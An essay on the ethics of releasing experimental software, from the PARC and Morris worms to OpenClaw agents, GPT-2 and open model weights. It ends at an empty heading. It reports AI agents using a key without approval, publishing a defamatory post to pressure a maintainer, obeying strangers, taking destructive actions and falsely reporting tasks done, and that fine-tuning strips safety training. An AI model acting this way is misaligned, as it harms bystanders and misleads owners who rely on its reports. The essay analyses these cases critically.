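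In the 1980s, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed requiring informed consent for engineering. Van de Poel finds this unworkable for most new technology. It is hard to identify everyone a technology might affect, and if each of them had to agree, one person could veto something that benefits everybody else. The information people would need to consent to an experimental technology may also not exist. He therefore derives sixteen conditions from four principles of medical ethics.

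| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor the experiment while protecting privacy; be able and willing to change or stop it; contain risks as far as is reasonable; scale up deliberately; keep the set-up flexible; do not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; settle who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
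| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people affected; get approval from a democratically legitimate body; let those people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Leave out vulnerable people, or protect them or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible, or compensate for it |

The condition on benefits requires only a reasonable expectation of benefit, not a calculation that benefits exceed risks, because nobody has the numbers to calculate that. Van de Poel also insists that each condition is an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, not an item on a checklist, so breaking one does not automatically make an experiment wrong.

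Van de Poel was thinking of technologies like self-driving cars, and the conditions fit a single researcher's software less well. No elected body approves a student's program, so the nearest equivalent is the people who run the network or project where the researcher wants to release it. But individual consent is often more practical for software than his argument suggests. A nuclear power station exposes either a whole region or nobody to its risks, while a researcher can often run a program only on the computers of people who agreed. One person's refusal then doesn't stop the others from taking part, which removes the main reason for giving up individual consent.

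### The worms at Xerox PARC

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center built some of the first worms to do useful work. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe a building with more than 100 networked computers, many of which did nothing at night except test their own memory. Each worm ran in several segments on different machines. If one segment stopped responding, the others checked other machines in turn for an idle one. A segment then sent the idle machine a request to restart and load the worm's program over the network. The worm could not take over a machine that was running something else.

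One worm put a cartoon of the day on people's screens, and another phoned people to wake them up. A third tested the network connections between as many as 120 machines.

Users sometimes left a disk spinning in an idle machine, and Shoch and Hupp thought that writing on it would be "a profoundly antisocial act". They left out the code that any program needs to operate the disk, so they could promise users that their files were safe without predicting what the worm would do. Anyone who wanted a machine back could restart it.

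Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running one night, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When someone restarted a machine, the worm loaded itself there and crashed it again. Some of the machines were in locked rooms. The researchers had built in an emergency message that ordered every worm on the network to stop, and it worked, but people still had to restart 100 crashed machines around the building. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the worm had become corrupted as it moved, but they never established the cause.

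Shoch and Hupp had included the emergency message because they had an "ill-formed but very real concern" that something like this might happen, though they had not foreseen the cause. Afterwards they wrote a separate program that monitored the network, kept a log, and could shrink or shut down a worm that grew beyond set limits. Later worms ran without trouble, one for over a month.

The experiment meets most of van de Poel's conditions on harm, although the automatic monitoring came only after the accident. It is less clear whether the users consented. Shoch and Hupp say that running a worm depended on the cooperation of users who trusted the programmers' judgment, but they do not describe asking each user. Still, the users were colleagues in one building who could find out about the worms, complain to the people responsible and take their machines back.

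### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the internet. At the time, the internet mainly connected universities, laboratories and military sites. The worm got into computers by exploiting errors in two common programs, using links between machines configured to trust each other, and guessing passwords.

According to the Second Circuit appeal court's decision in *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford analysed the worm at Purdue University while it was spreading. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, written before the trial, he called the motive a mystery and criticised people who claimed to know it. He found no code for destroying data, which suggests that Morris did not intend immediate damage. But he also found nothing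 that would stop the worm from spreading, and several features that hid it. Morris released it from a computer at MIT to conceal that it came from Cornell.

Even if Morris only wanted to demonstrate the flaws, he could have reported them to the people who maintained the programs, or shown the attack on a few machines whose owners agreed. Under Van de Poel's framework, researchers should exhaust such alternatives before they experiment on the public.

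Morris did not want copies to pile up on one machine, because that would slow it down and draw attention. According to the Second Circuit, he therefore programmed the worm to check whether each computer already had a copy. But an administrator could have protected a machine by making it always report a copy, so Morris made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He underestimated how often the worm would check. He had also expected people to shut their computers down every week or two, which would remove the copies.

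Spafford's analysis of the code differs slightly. He found that one copy in seven never checked for others at all. Copies that did check and were selected to stop kept running until they had done a considerable amount of password guessing. The check could also fail on busy machines, so the safeguard worked less well as the overload grew worse.

A rough calculation shows why one in seven was too many. Spafford records that a machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts in seven and a half hours. If an infected machine were asked 225 times whether it already had the worm and answered yes each time, the rule the court describes would add about 32 copies in one night, so restarting the machine once a week would not help much.

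Morris did not foresee how fast the worm would spread, but he planned for it to spread widely and to be hard to kill. Federal officials told Spafford that they had records of early versions running on Cornell's computers, so Morris had apparently done some testing. A small test could easily have misled him, because the number of attempts to infect each machine rises with the number of infected machines that can reach it. That is a reason to increase the scale in steps and to include a limit that works even if the estimate of the spread is wrong. For the worm, a date after which every copy deleted itself would have been enough.

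When Morris saw what was happening, he phoned a friend at Harvard, who posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm at 3.34 the next morning. The overloaded network delayed the message for more than 24 hours. By then people at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue had worked out their own defences.

Nobody counted the infected machines, but the usual estimate is about 6,000. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, later wrote that he was present when people arrived at this figure by guessing that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected a tenth of them. Spafford also put the network at over 60,000 machines but thought the worm had affected less than 5 per cent, which would be under 3,000. The court instead estimated the cost of dealing with the worm at each site, which ranged from $200 to more than $53,000. The sites included medical research facilities. Some sites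 were still disconnected three weeks later because their administrators doubted that the network was secure.

Some people said that Morris deserved a reward for exposing the flaws, and that the victims had invited the attack by neglecting security. Spafford compared the second claim to blaming an arson victim for not building her house of fireproof metal. Many sites had no staff who could fix the software, or no budget for a new version. The worm did have some social benefit because it led to repairs, but Morris imposed the disruption on people who had no say in whether it was worth it.

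### What United States v. Morris decided

Morris was prosecuted in an early case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The 1986 version made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation and thereby damage information or prevent authorised use, if this caused losses of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole offence, and that the government therefore had to prove he meant to stop people from using their computers.

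The Second Circuit disagreed, mainly because of how Congress had changed the law. A 1984 provision had required the offender to act "knowingly" both in gaining access and in doing the damage. Congress replaced it in 1986 with one that used "intentionally" and put the word only before the part about access. The judges conceded that a few remarks in the committee reports supported Morris, but thought the wording, structure and purpose of the new provision outweighed them.

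Morris also argued that he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and could legitimately send mail to other computers, so at most he had exceeded his authorisation. The court replied that he had used the mail program to get into other computers through a hole he had found in it, not to send mail. The worm had also guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. The court upheld his conviction and his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

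The law professor Orin Kerr (2018) notes that another appeal court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Sablan*, a 1996 case under a later version of the statute in which the defendant also claimed not to have intended the damage. But the rule does not apply to every computer crime. The later text in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* includes an offence of knowingly transmitting a program and intentionally causing damage with it.

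The law required intent only for the break-in, which Morris had planned, so his surprise at the crashes was no defence. The court did not need to decide whether he was reckless or should have foreseen them. By the moral argument about consent, too, Morris wronged the computers' owners by breaking in, and he would have wronged them, though less seriously, even if no computer had crashed. Neither argument settles how to judge a program that harms people without breaking into any computer.

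### Spafford's case against loose experiments

Spafford returned to the subject in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994), when some researchers began to ask whether computer viruses were alive. Unlike worms, viruses attach themselves to other programs. Spafford compared them with a list of properties of life from Farmer and Belin's essay and concluded that they lacked several. For example, viruses did not evolve, because programmers made all the changes.

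His main concern was that the idea, if it caught on, would attract careless people to write viruses. Contests for the most useful or the shortest virus had already begun. He considered viruses unethical because they run without the computer owner's knowledge or consent, their authors cannot recall them, and even those meant to be harmless do damage through bugs and unexpected interactions. Some of the viruses then causing trouble had started as experiments that escaped.

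Spafford also said that releasing an experimental virus was poor science, because the experiment has no controls, no strong hypothesis and no consent from its subjects. This is a good argument against defending a release as research, because a virus loose on unknown machines produces little usable data. Its author cannot see where it went or compare infected computers with similar uninfected ones. The PARC researchers could learn much more from their accident because they kept logs and knew every machine.

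Spafford compared experiments on computer viruses to experiments on smallpox or anthrax. The comparison exaggerates the usual harm, since a virus that deletes files is not a fatal disease. It suits the remedy better, because scientists do study smallpox in laboratories designed for it. Spafford suggested that research could continue in a specially built computing environment so unlike any real computer that a virus would not work outside it, which is the safeguard Tierra used. Researchers could also study existing viruses.

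### The dispute over good viruses

Fred Cohen, who gave computer viruses their first formal definition in the 1980s, thought some could be beneficial. His best-known example was a virus that saved disk space. With the user's permission, it would compress a program, attach itself, and unpack the program whenever someone ran it. Cohen reported successful tests.

The virus researcher Bontchev, in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, gathered twelve arguments against beneficial viruses. Several were technical, including that a virus's writer cannot control where it goes, that the copies waste resources, and that a bug is very hard to correct once thousands of copies have spread. Others were legal or ethical, for instance that a virus changes programs without authorisation and that a criminal could adapt a useful one. Bontchev also argued that people need to trust what is on their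 computers and would not trust a virus, whatever its writer intended.

Part of the dispute was about what counts as a virus. As Spafford pointed out, Cohen's definition was broad enough to include ordinary compilers and editors, whereas Cohen's critics meant programs that spread without permission. Cohen's compression virus asked for permission first, so the objection about consent does not apply to it in the same way. But asking also removes most of the reason for using a virus. A user who is willing to have programs compressed can install a compression program, which does the job without spreading and is easier to remove. Replication is most useful for reaching computers whose owners have not agreed to run the software.

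The best case for a good virus is one that repairs computers whose owners neglect them. Attackers use such computers to send spam and spread infections, so the neglect endangers other people too. In *Benevolent Worms*, the security expert Schneier understands the appeal but calls the idea terrible, because patching a machine without its owner's consent is wrong whatever the program carries. In another post with the same title, Schneier (2005) adds that a self-propagating program cannot be shut down when its author finds a mistake. In 2003 a worm called Welchia removed another worm from infected computers and installed Microsoft's patch, but it searched for new machines so aggressively that it overloaded networks.

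According to WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011), Bontchev himself made a strong case for one virus-like system, the automatic updating of antivirus software. Something close to it is now normal. Customers agree to receive updates, and the company knows what it has sent and can send a correction. Updates can still cause accidents. In July 2024 a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it in less than two hours, but as at PARC, people had to repair many machines by hand. Agreement and central control did not prevent the failure, but people quickly knew who had caused it and how to fix it.

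### OpenClaw and Moltbook

When an AI agent affects a bystander, it often does so without entering that person's computer. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It is free software that people run on their own computers and connect to a language model, their messaging apps and often their email and files. It then carries out tasks without asking about every step. OpenClaw spread quickly, and such agents soon had access to many people's accounts.

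Steinberger has described in interviews how an early version of his agent surprised him. He sent it a voice message, and it replied even though he had not programmed it to handle sound. It had identified the file type, converted the file, found a key on his computer for one of OpenAI's services, and sent the recording there to be transcribed. He was delighted, but the agent had used the key for a purpose he had not approved, which in another setting would be a security incident. Steinberger was both the developer and the owner, so nobody else had reason to complain.

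People who install OpenClaw choose to take the risk, even if many of them underestimate it. But an agent with access to their inbox can also affect people who never agreed to that risk, by reading a friend's private message or sending a colleague a false statement. The user's consent covers only the user's own files and accounts.

Moltbook put many such agents on one discussion site. Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, launched it at the end of January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post, while people watched. He said that AI had written all of the code. To join, a user told an agent to read a page of instructions, one of which was to return every few hours for new ones. Whoever controlled the site could therefore send instructions to a large number of agents at once, many of which had access to their owners' accounts.

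Within days the site claimed to have about 1.5 million agents. Posts discussed whether agents were conscious, set out a religion based on lobsters, and proposed channels that humans could not read. Some prominent AI researchers expressed amazement, and screenshots spread widely.

Much of this looked less remarkable on closer inspection. In early February the security company Wiz reported that the site's database was open to anyone who knew where to look. The database showed about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, roughly 88 agents each, and the site had no effective way to check that an account belonged to an AI. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, looked into three popular screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He linked two to people marketing messaging apps for AI and could not find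 the third post on the site.

Some posts did come from agents acting with little direction, but without records of what people had told their agents to do, nobody could reliably tell which. As an experiment on self-organisation among agents, Moltbook therefore had the fault Spafford found in experimental viruses. Even without human fakery, a language model trained on a great deal of science fiction is likely to write about secret robot societies when it posts on a forum for robots.

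The open database weakened the site's case more than the fake posts did. It exposed email addresses and private messages, and the credentials in it would have let a stranger take over any agent's account. Schlicht's team closed the hole within hours of hearing from Wiz. Under van de Poel's conditions, though, the team should have tested the site before it grew to more than a million accounts. A trial with a hundred agents and an outside security check would have taken little effort.

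### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts, maintained by volunteers. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to its code. The change responded to a request for a minor speed improvement, which the project had labelled as suitable for newcomers (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, saw that an AI had written the change and closed the proposal. The project's policy required a human contributor, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*.

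The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun. It answered with a link to a blog post it had written, which named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, published on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh called the agent's post an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The story drew international attention, and some of the coverage attributed quotations to him that an AI had made up.

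The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared, and he apologised to Shambaugh. Because he is anonymous, his account is hard to check, and he had an obvious interest in saying the agent acted alone.

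The operator said he ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. According to Shambaugh's follow-up post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, this kept the operator's personal data from leaking. It did not protect the maintainers, because the agent could still publish whatever it wrote. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This removed a form of outside monitoring, and by his own account he was not reading the posts himself.

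The operator could have stopped the agent at any time, but Shambaugh notes that it kept running for six days after the attack appeared and that the operator did not explain why. The operator could say that the attack surprised him, but once it was public, he either knew about it and left the agent running or was not paying attention to an experiment on other people.

The maintainers had not agreed to the experiment, whoever is to blame for the post. Matplotlib invites contributions from strangers, but the project had said that it wanted them from people, so the invitation did not cover the agent. In the operator's defence, closing an unwanted contribution usually takes a few minutes, and maintainers also receive angry messages from human contributors. Unlike the Morris worm, MJ Rathbun did not break into anything. It used the contribution system as any member of the public could, so a rule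 against unauthorised access would not address most of what was wrong.

It is reasonable to ask whether agents can contribute useful code, and there were easy ways to study this with consent. The operator could have let the agent work on a private copy of matplotlib and compared its changes with ones the maintainers had accepted, or looked for a project that welcomed AI contributions. He could also have read everything before the agent published it, which would have taken him some time but spared Shambaugh the attack. The harm is difficult to reverse because an apology does not remove copies of the accusation from the internet.

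### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), published later that month, studied similar agents among people who had agreed to deal with them. Natalie Shapira and colleagues set up several OpenClaw agents in a laboratory and gave them lasting memory, email accounts, storage, the ability to run commands and access to a chat server. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some making ordinary requests and others trying to make them misbehave.

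Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed private information and took destructive actions on their own systems. Some accepted a false identity, and some passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Two agents kept answering each other for over a week, using computing resources that their owners paid for.

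In one case, a participant asked someone else's agent to keep a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so to remove the one containing the secret, it disabled its own local email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still on the mail provider's server, so the secret was no safer, and the agent's owner had lost the use of the email. In several other cases, agents also reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not, so an owner who relied on their reports would not have known that anything was wrong.

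The study does not measure how often such failures happen. Many of the participants were looking for weaknesses, and Shapira and colleagues chose cases that illustrated them. The agents also resisted some attempts at manipulation. But in two weeks, twenty people found a wide range of problems, several of them serious for anyone whose private messages an agent holds. An operator who reads the study and then lets a similar agent interact with strangers can no longer call these kinds of failure unforeseeable.

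The participants had an advantage over Shambaugh because they knew they were dealing with experimental agents and expected trouble. A volunteer maintainer may take an accusation or a request at face value. A laboratory study can therefore show what agents do to people more easily than how unprepared people cope. To study how people cope, a researcher could ask a real project to host a trial, tell its members when it will run and give them a way to switch the agent off. Knowing about the trial might change how the members behaved, but the researcher would have asked them first.

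## Release: comparison with the dispute over powerful AI models

A researcher who wants to try an agent on one open-source project can ask its members first, but one who publishes the agent's code can't ask everyone it might affect, because nobody knows who will run it or where. Developers of powerful AI models have argued about a similar problem since 2019, when OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2. Most of the argument now concerns open weights, which are a model's trained parameters, published so that anyone can run and alter the model.

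### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from a system that nobody outside the company can use to one whose components are all public. The table leaves out one level, staged release, because it is a schedule for moving between the others, and adds the case of a paper published without code.

| What outsiders get | What they can do with it | Can the developer take it back? |
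|---|---|---|
| A paper without code | Learn the method and try to rebuild the system | No |
| A hosted system, such as a chatbot on a website | Send requests and read the answers | Yes |
| An API, through which other programs can use the system | Build products on it, and sometimes adjust it within limits | Yes |
| A download for approved people | Run, study and alter it on their own machines | Not reliably, because copies leak |
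| Code or weights for everyone | The same, and pass it on | No |

A developer can withdraw a system only while it runs on computers the developer controls. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Nobody could carry out such an order for weights people had already downloaded.

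Restricting downloads to approved people does not reliably keep a model's weights from spreading. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers in 2023, and the weights soon became available to almost anyone. Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for a while before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call the release of weights one-directional, since a developer can release a closed model later but cannot withdraw weights that are already public. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models. Because release cannot be undone, there is reason to wait when in doubt, although people who would benefit from the model go without it in the meantime.

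The less a system costs to rebuild, the more people can rebuild it from a published paper. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, so few readers of a paper about them could have made their own. But withholding the code of a small open-ended program like Tierra, which ran on a laptop, may achieve little once the paper is out.

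### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published only the smallest because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

The 355-million-parameter model followed in May, along with text generated by all four sizes, which researchers could use to learn to detect such text. OpenAI published the 774-million version in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI wanted to learn from each size before releasing the next because larger models generally wrote better. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the strategy as a way to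 gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and complained that outsiders could not check claims about a model they could not examine. Some also thought, largely correctly, that withholding the model was pointless because others could build their own. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, replicated it and meant to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it was feasible.

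OpenAI gave four outside research institutions early access to study its larger models under a legal agreement, which required them to submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds, but it still had the power to block research that examined its own decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it if they reported something unflattering.

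Meanwhile, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found some people discussing misuse, but most seemed to lack the skill to carry it out, and the discussion had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention after the announcement had prompted the discussion. They found no direct misuse in public forums but acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals would be harder to observe.

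OpenAI concluded that the benefits were real, that there was minimal evidence of planned misuse, and that motivated people could replicate the model anyway. It recommended that laboratories communicate better, because it had mostly been unable to find out how far other groups had got with their own versions.

The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second seems more likely, since no obvious wave of abuse followed the full release either. But OpenAI could not have known this in February, and waiting nine months was a fairly easy way to find out. Solaiman found that restricted access became more common in the years after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies.

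### Arguments over open weights

Openness lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some safety research is impossible without a model's weights, and that the filters on hosted models can interfere with other research. One group wanted to simulate how people behave online, including their abusive comments, which most hosted models would have suppressed. Companies also retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them.

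Another argument for open release is that a hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers to look for security weaknesses, without sending sensitive data to an AI company or depending on it to keep offering the service. Open release is also said to spread power, because the developer of a closed model decides what behaviour is acceptable for all its users, whereas users of an open model can decide for themselves. If they adapt it in many ways, their versions are also less likely to fail in the same way at the same time.

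Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee these benefits. Researchers cannot trace a bias back to the training data from the weights alone, and most developers of open models keep that data private. It is also possible that no one will inspect the model.

The main argument against open weights is that people can remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train a model further. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid the safety training. Developers have also tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, but in one case further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the method. One skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for people who could not have removed them themselves. Users also sometimes weaken the safeguards by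 accident when they train a model on ordinary data. The developer cannot see any of this happening, and a corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it.

Hosted models have weak safeguards too, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. But unlike the developer of an open model, a company that discovers misuse of a hosted model can block the user or change the model for everyone.

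One of the most durable safeguards Tse and colleagues found is to filter hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and further training has nothing to bring back. The Xerox researchers took a similar approach when they left the code for operating the disk out of their worms. But a user can still give the model a dangerous document to read, and another programmer could have added the disk code to the worms.

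### Marginal risk

Looking at a release in isolation can make it seem more dangerous than it is. A model that explains how a disease spreads adds little if an encyclopaedia explains it equally well. The test of marginal risk therefore asks how much harm a release adds to what is already possible. Kapoor and colleagues divide it into six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
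2. Find out how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
3. Find out what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

They tried the test on two threats in 2024. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models let non-experts make them, and many of these models could run on a phone or laptop. For automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they judged the added risk to be low, because attackers already had tools and defenders could use the models as well. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, though they did not think this made the studies wrong.

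How much an open model adds depends on what it is compared with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), which summarises this work, mentions two possible baselines, closed models and older technology. An open model might add little to what customers of a closed model can already do, but a great deal to what people can do with a search engine. The answer also changes with time. The finding about vulnerabilities was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. By 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks that people had believed highly secure. That model is not open, so it does not refute the 2024 analysis, but the analysis is no longer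 a reliable basis for deciding whether to release an equally capable model openly.

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If each new model is 5 per cent riskier than the one before, each increase looks minor, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times what it was. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the cumulative trend. A developer could also compare each release with both a fixed starting point and the latest competitor.

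### When nobody can list the dangers

The test starts with naming a threat, which is hard when the builder expects the software to produce things nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not cover "unknown unknowns". The test also leaves out what is lost by not releasing a model and offers no way to weigh benefits against risks, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release anything.

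For open-ended software, the test works better if it compares what systems can access rather than what they might do. Ray did not foresee Tierra's parasites, but he foresaw that organisms might spread to other computers, which was the danger that mattered to outsiders. Someone who publishes a new self-modifying agent could ask what it can access that earlier agents could not. An agent that runs in the same kind of container with the same permissions adds little access, however oddly it behaves, while one that comes connected to an email account adds a lot.

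This version of the test would still miss some dangers. A more capable agent can do more damage with the same access, and a researcher can carry a harmful discovery out of the sandbox in their notes.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers look for the worst case before release by training their own model to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and hacking, then measuring what it can do. The nearest equivalent for a self-modifying agent would be a long isolated run that rewarded it for damaging simulated targets. This would reveal more than ordinary use would, but testers would still choose which dangers to look for. Tse and colleagues also want developers to test again after any material change to a model's training, structure or tools. A self-modifying agent may make such a change every time it accepts an edit, so the retesting would have to happen during the run.

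### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful developers sometimes misjudge whether a system is safe to release, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will. Suppose that ten groups have a system that is too dangerous to release, and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that none releases it is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. With twenty groups, it would be about 64 per cent.

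*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the problem and showed that groups who all want the common good will act too often if each follows its own judgment. The name echoes the winner's curse at auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much. The highest bid tends to come from whoever most overestimated the value, just as a dangerous release tends to come from whoever most underestimated the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone.

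The GPT-2 case had this structure. OpenAI and Leahy withheld their models, but the Brown group's decision to release was enough to make a similar model public. Whether the Brown group made a mistake is less clear.

One objection to the calculation is that the groups do not judge independently. AI researchers read the same papers, use the same tests and move between the same employers. If all ten groups relied on a single assessment, the chance of a wrong release would be 5 per cent instead of 40, and the real figure presumably lies between the two. But with a single assessment, the groups' agreement would be no better evidence of safety than one group's opinion, and if the assessment were wrong, all ten would release the system.

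Another objection is that groups can also be wrong to withhold a system. If each of the ten groups had a veto and a 5 per cent chance of misjudging a harmless system as dangerous, the system would have a 40 per cent chance of staying unpublished. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of new ideas already discourage people from acting alone, so a general rule of conformity would hold back progress. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that much important progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. *Against Multilateralism* (2019) similarly argues that requiring consensus burdens every action, while laws burden only the actions that break them.

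The historical argument is weaker for releases that nobody can reverse, such as published model weights, than for a mistaken theory of the planets, which other astronomers can correct. Law works best when legislators can describe the harmful act in advance, which is difficult with software meant to surprise its developers. But most software, including most artificial life, could do so little harm that giving every competent group a veto over its release would be absurd.

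*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* raises a third objection, that the result holds only if each group ignores what the others' restraint implies. Suppose three groups, each right 75 per cent of the time, are judging a system that beforehand seemed equally likely to be harmful or harmless. One thinks it harmless, but the other two have held back because they think it harmful. Given their restraint, the first group has only a 25 per cent chance of being right, so it should hold back too.

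If every group reasons like this, however, all of them stay silent whatever they believe, and their silence no longer means anything. The post's solution is for each group that favours release to go ahead only some of the time. With 15 groups that are each right 75 per cent of the time, and with the two kinds of mistake equally bad, that would be about 15 per cent of the time. The same assumptions give these chances of error:

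| How the 15 groups decide | Harmful system released | Harmless system withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own judgment | 99% | Almost never |
| Each one in favour goes ahead about 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

The vote is a realistic model of groups sharing their judgments before anyone acts, though no laboratory will decide by lot whether to publish. It works only if the groups judge separately and report honestly, and if all of them take part, because a single group outside the vote can still release the system. A commenter on the first LessWrong post summarized the advice as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Researchers who build self-modifying agents could follow it by asking a few other groups for written opinions before publishing an agent with unusual access.

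### Four kinds of release compared

| | Artificial-life simulator | Self-modifying agent's code | Agent framework, such as OpenClaw | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is handed over | A virtual world, its rules and often a first organism | Code that rewrites itself, sometimes with its evolved versions | Software that connects a model to a user's tools and accounts | A model's trained parameters |
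| Source of surprise | Mutation and selection | The agent's own edits | The model's choices, and messages from strangers | Abilities nobody tested for, and later changes by users |
| Reach | The simulated memory, unless there is a bug | Whatever the user's sandbox allows | The user's accounts and the people the user deals with | Nothing until someone runs the model, then whatever they connect to it |
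| Recall | None, but each user can switch it off | None for copies; users can stop their own runs | None for copies; the developer can offer updates | None for copies; users can stop their own runs |
| Who can add safeguards | The author, in the design of the virtual computer | Mainly the user; the author can set safe defaults | The developer, the user and any company hosting the model | The developer before release, then hosting companies and users |

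In all four cases the author loses control of the copies, but that matters least for the simulator because its safeguard comes with it. The agent's code and the weights work just as well without their safeguards, so the author depends on users to keep the safeguards in place.

Kapoor and colleagues found no settled practice for dividing safety work between the developers and users of open models. They ask developers to state which precautions they have taken and which they leave to others. It would be useful for developers of self-modifying agents to do the same. For example, they could state that the code has only ever run in a container without network access. Such a notice takes almost no effort to write, and it tells anyone who plans to run the code on a work computer that it has not been tested under those conditions.

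### Misuse and the software's own behaviour

The comparison is limited because the feared harms have different causes. Opponents of open weights worry mainly about misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to commit fraud or build a weapon. The usual worry about open-ended software is that a well-meaning user will start a program that does something the user never wanted.

Criminal misuse of a powerful model and careless use of a self-modifying agent need different remedies. OpenAI sorted GPT-2's potential abusers by skill and resources, and Tse and colleagues do the same for newer models, because the danger from a criminal depends on how much he can do. With a self-modifying agent, the user's care matters more. Checking the identity of people who download the agent would keep out some criminals, but it would not stop an honest student from forgetting to close a network connection.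 A sandbox would help the student, but a criminal could remove it.

A developer can predict a good deal of the misuse of a powerful AI model by asking what a fraudster would want from it. This method would not have predicted how Tierra's organisms behaved, because they had no goals and their behaviour depended on which variants happened to survive.

So arguments from one field do not automatically apply to the other. Whether information is already online is relevant to whether a model helps a criminal, but has little bearing on whether an agent will delete its user's files. Similarly, the case against open weights is no reason to keep an artificial-life simulator secret, since a criminal could do very little with one.

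### Models that companies held back in 2026

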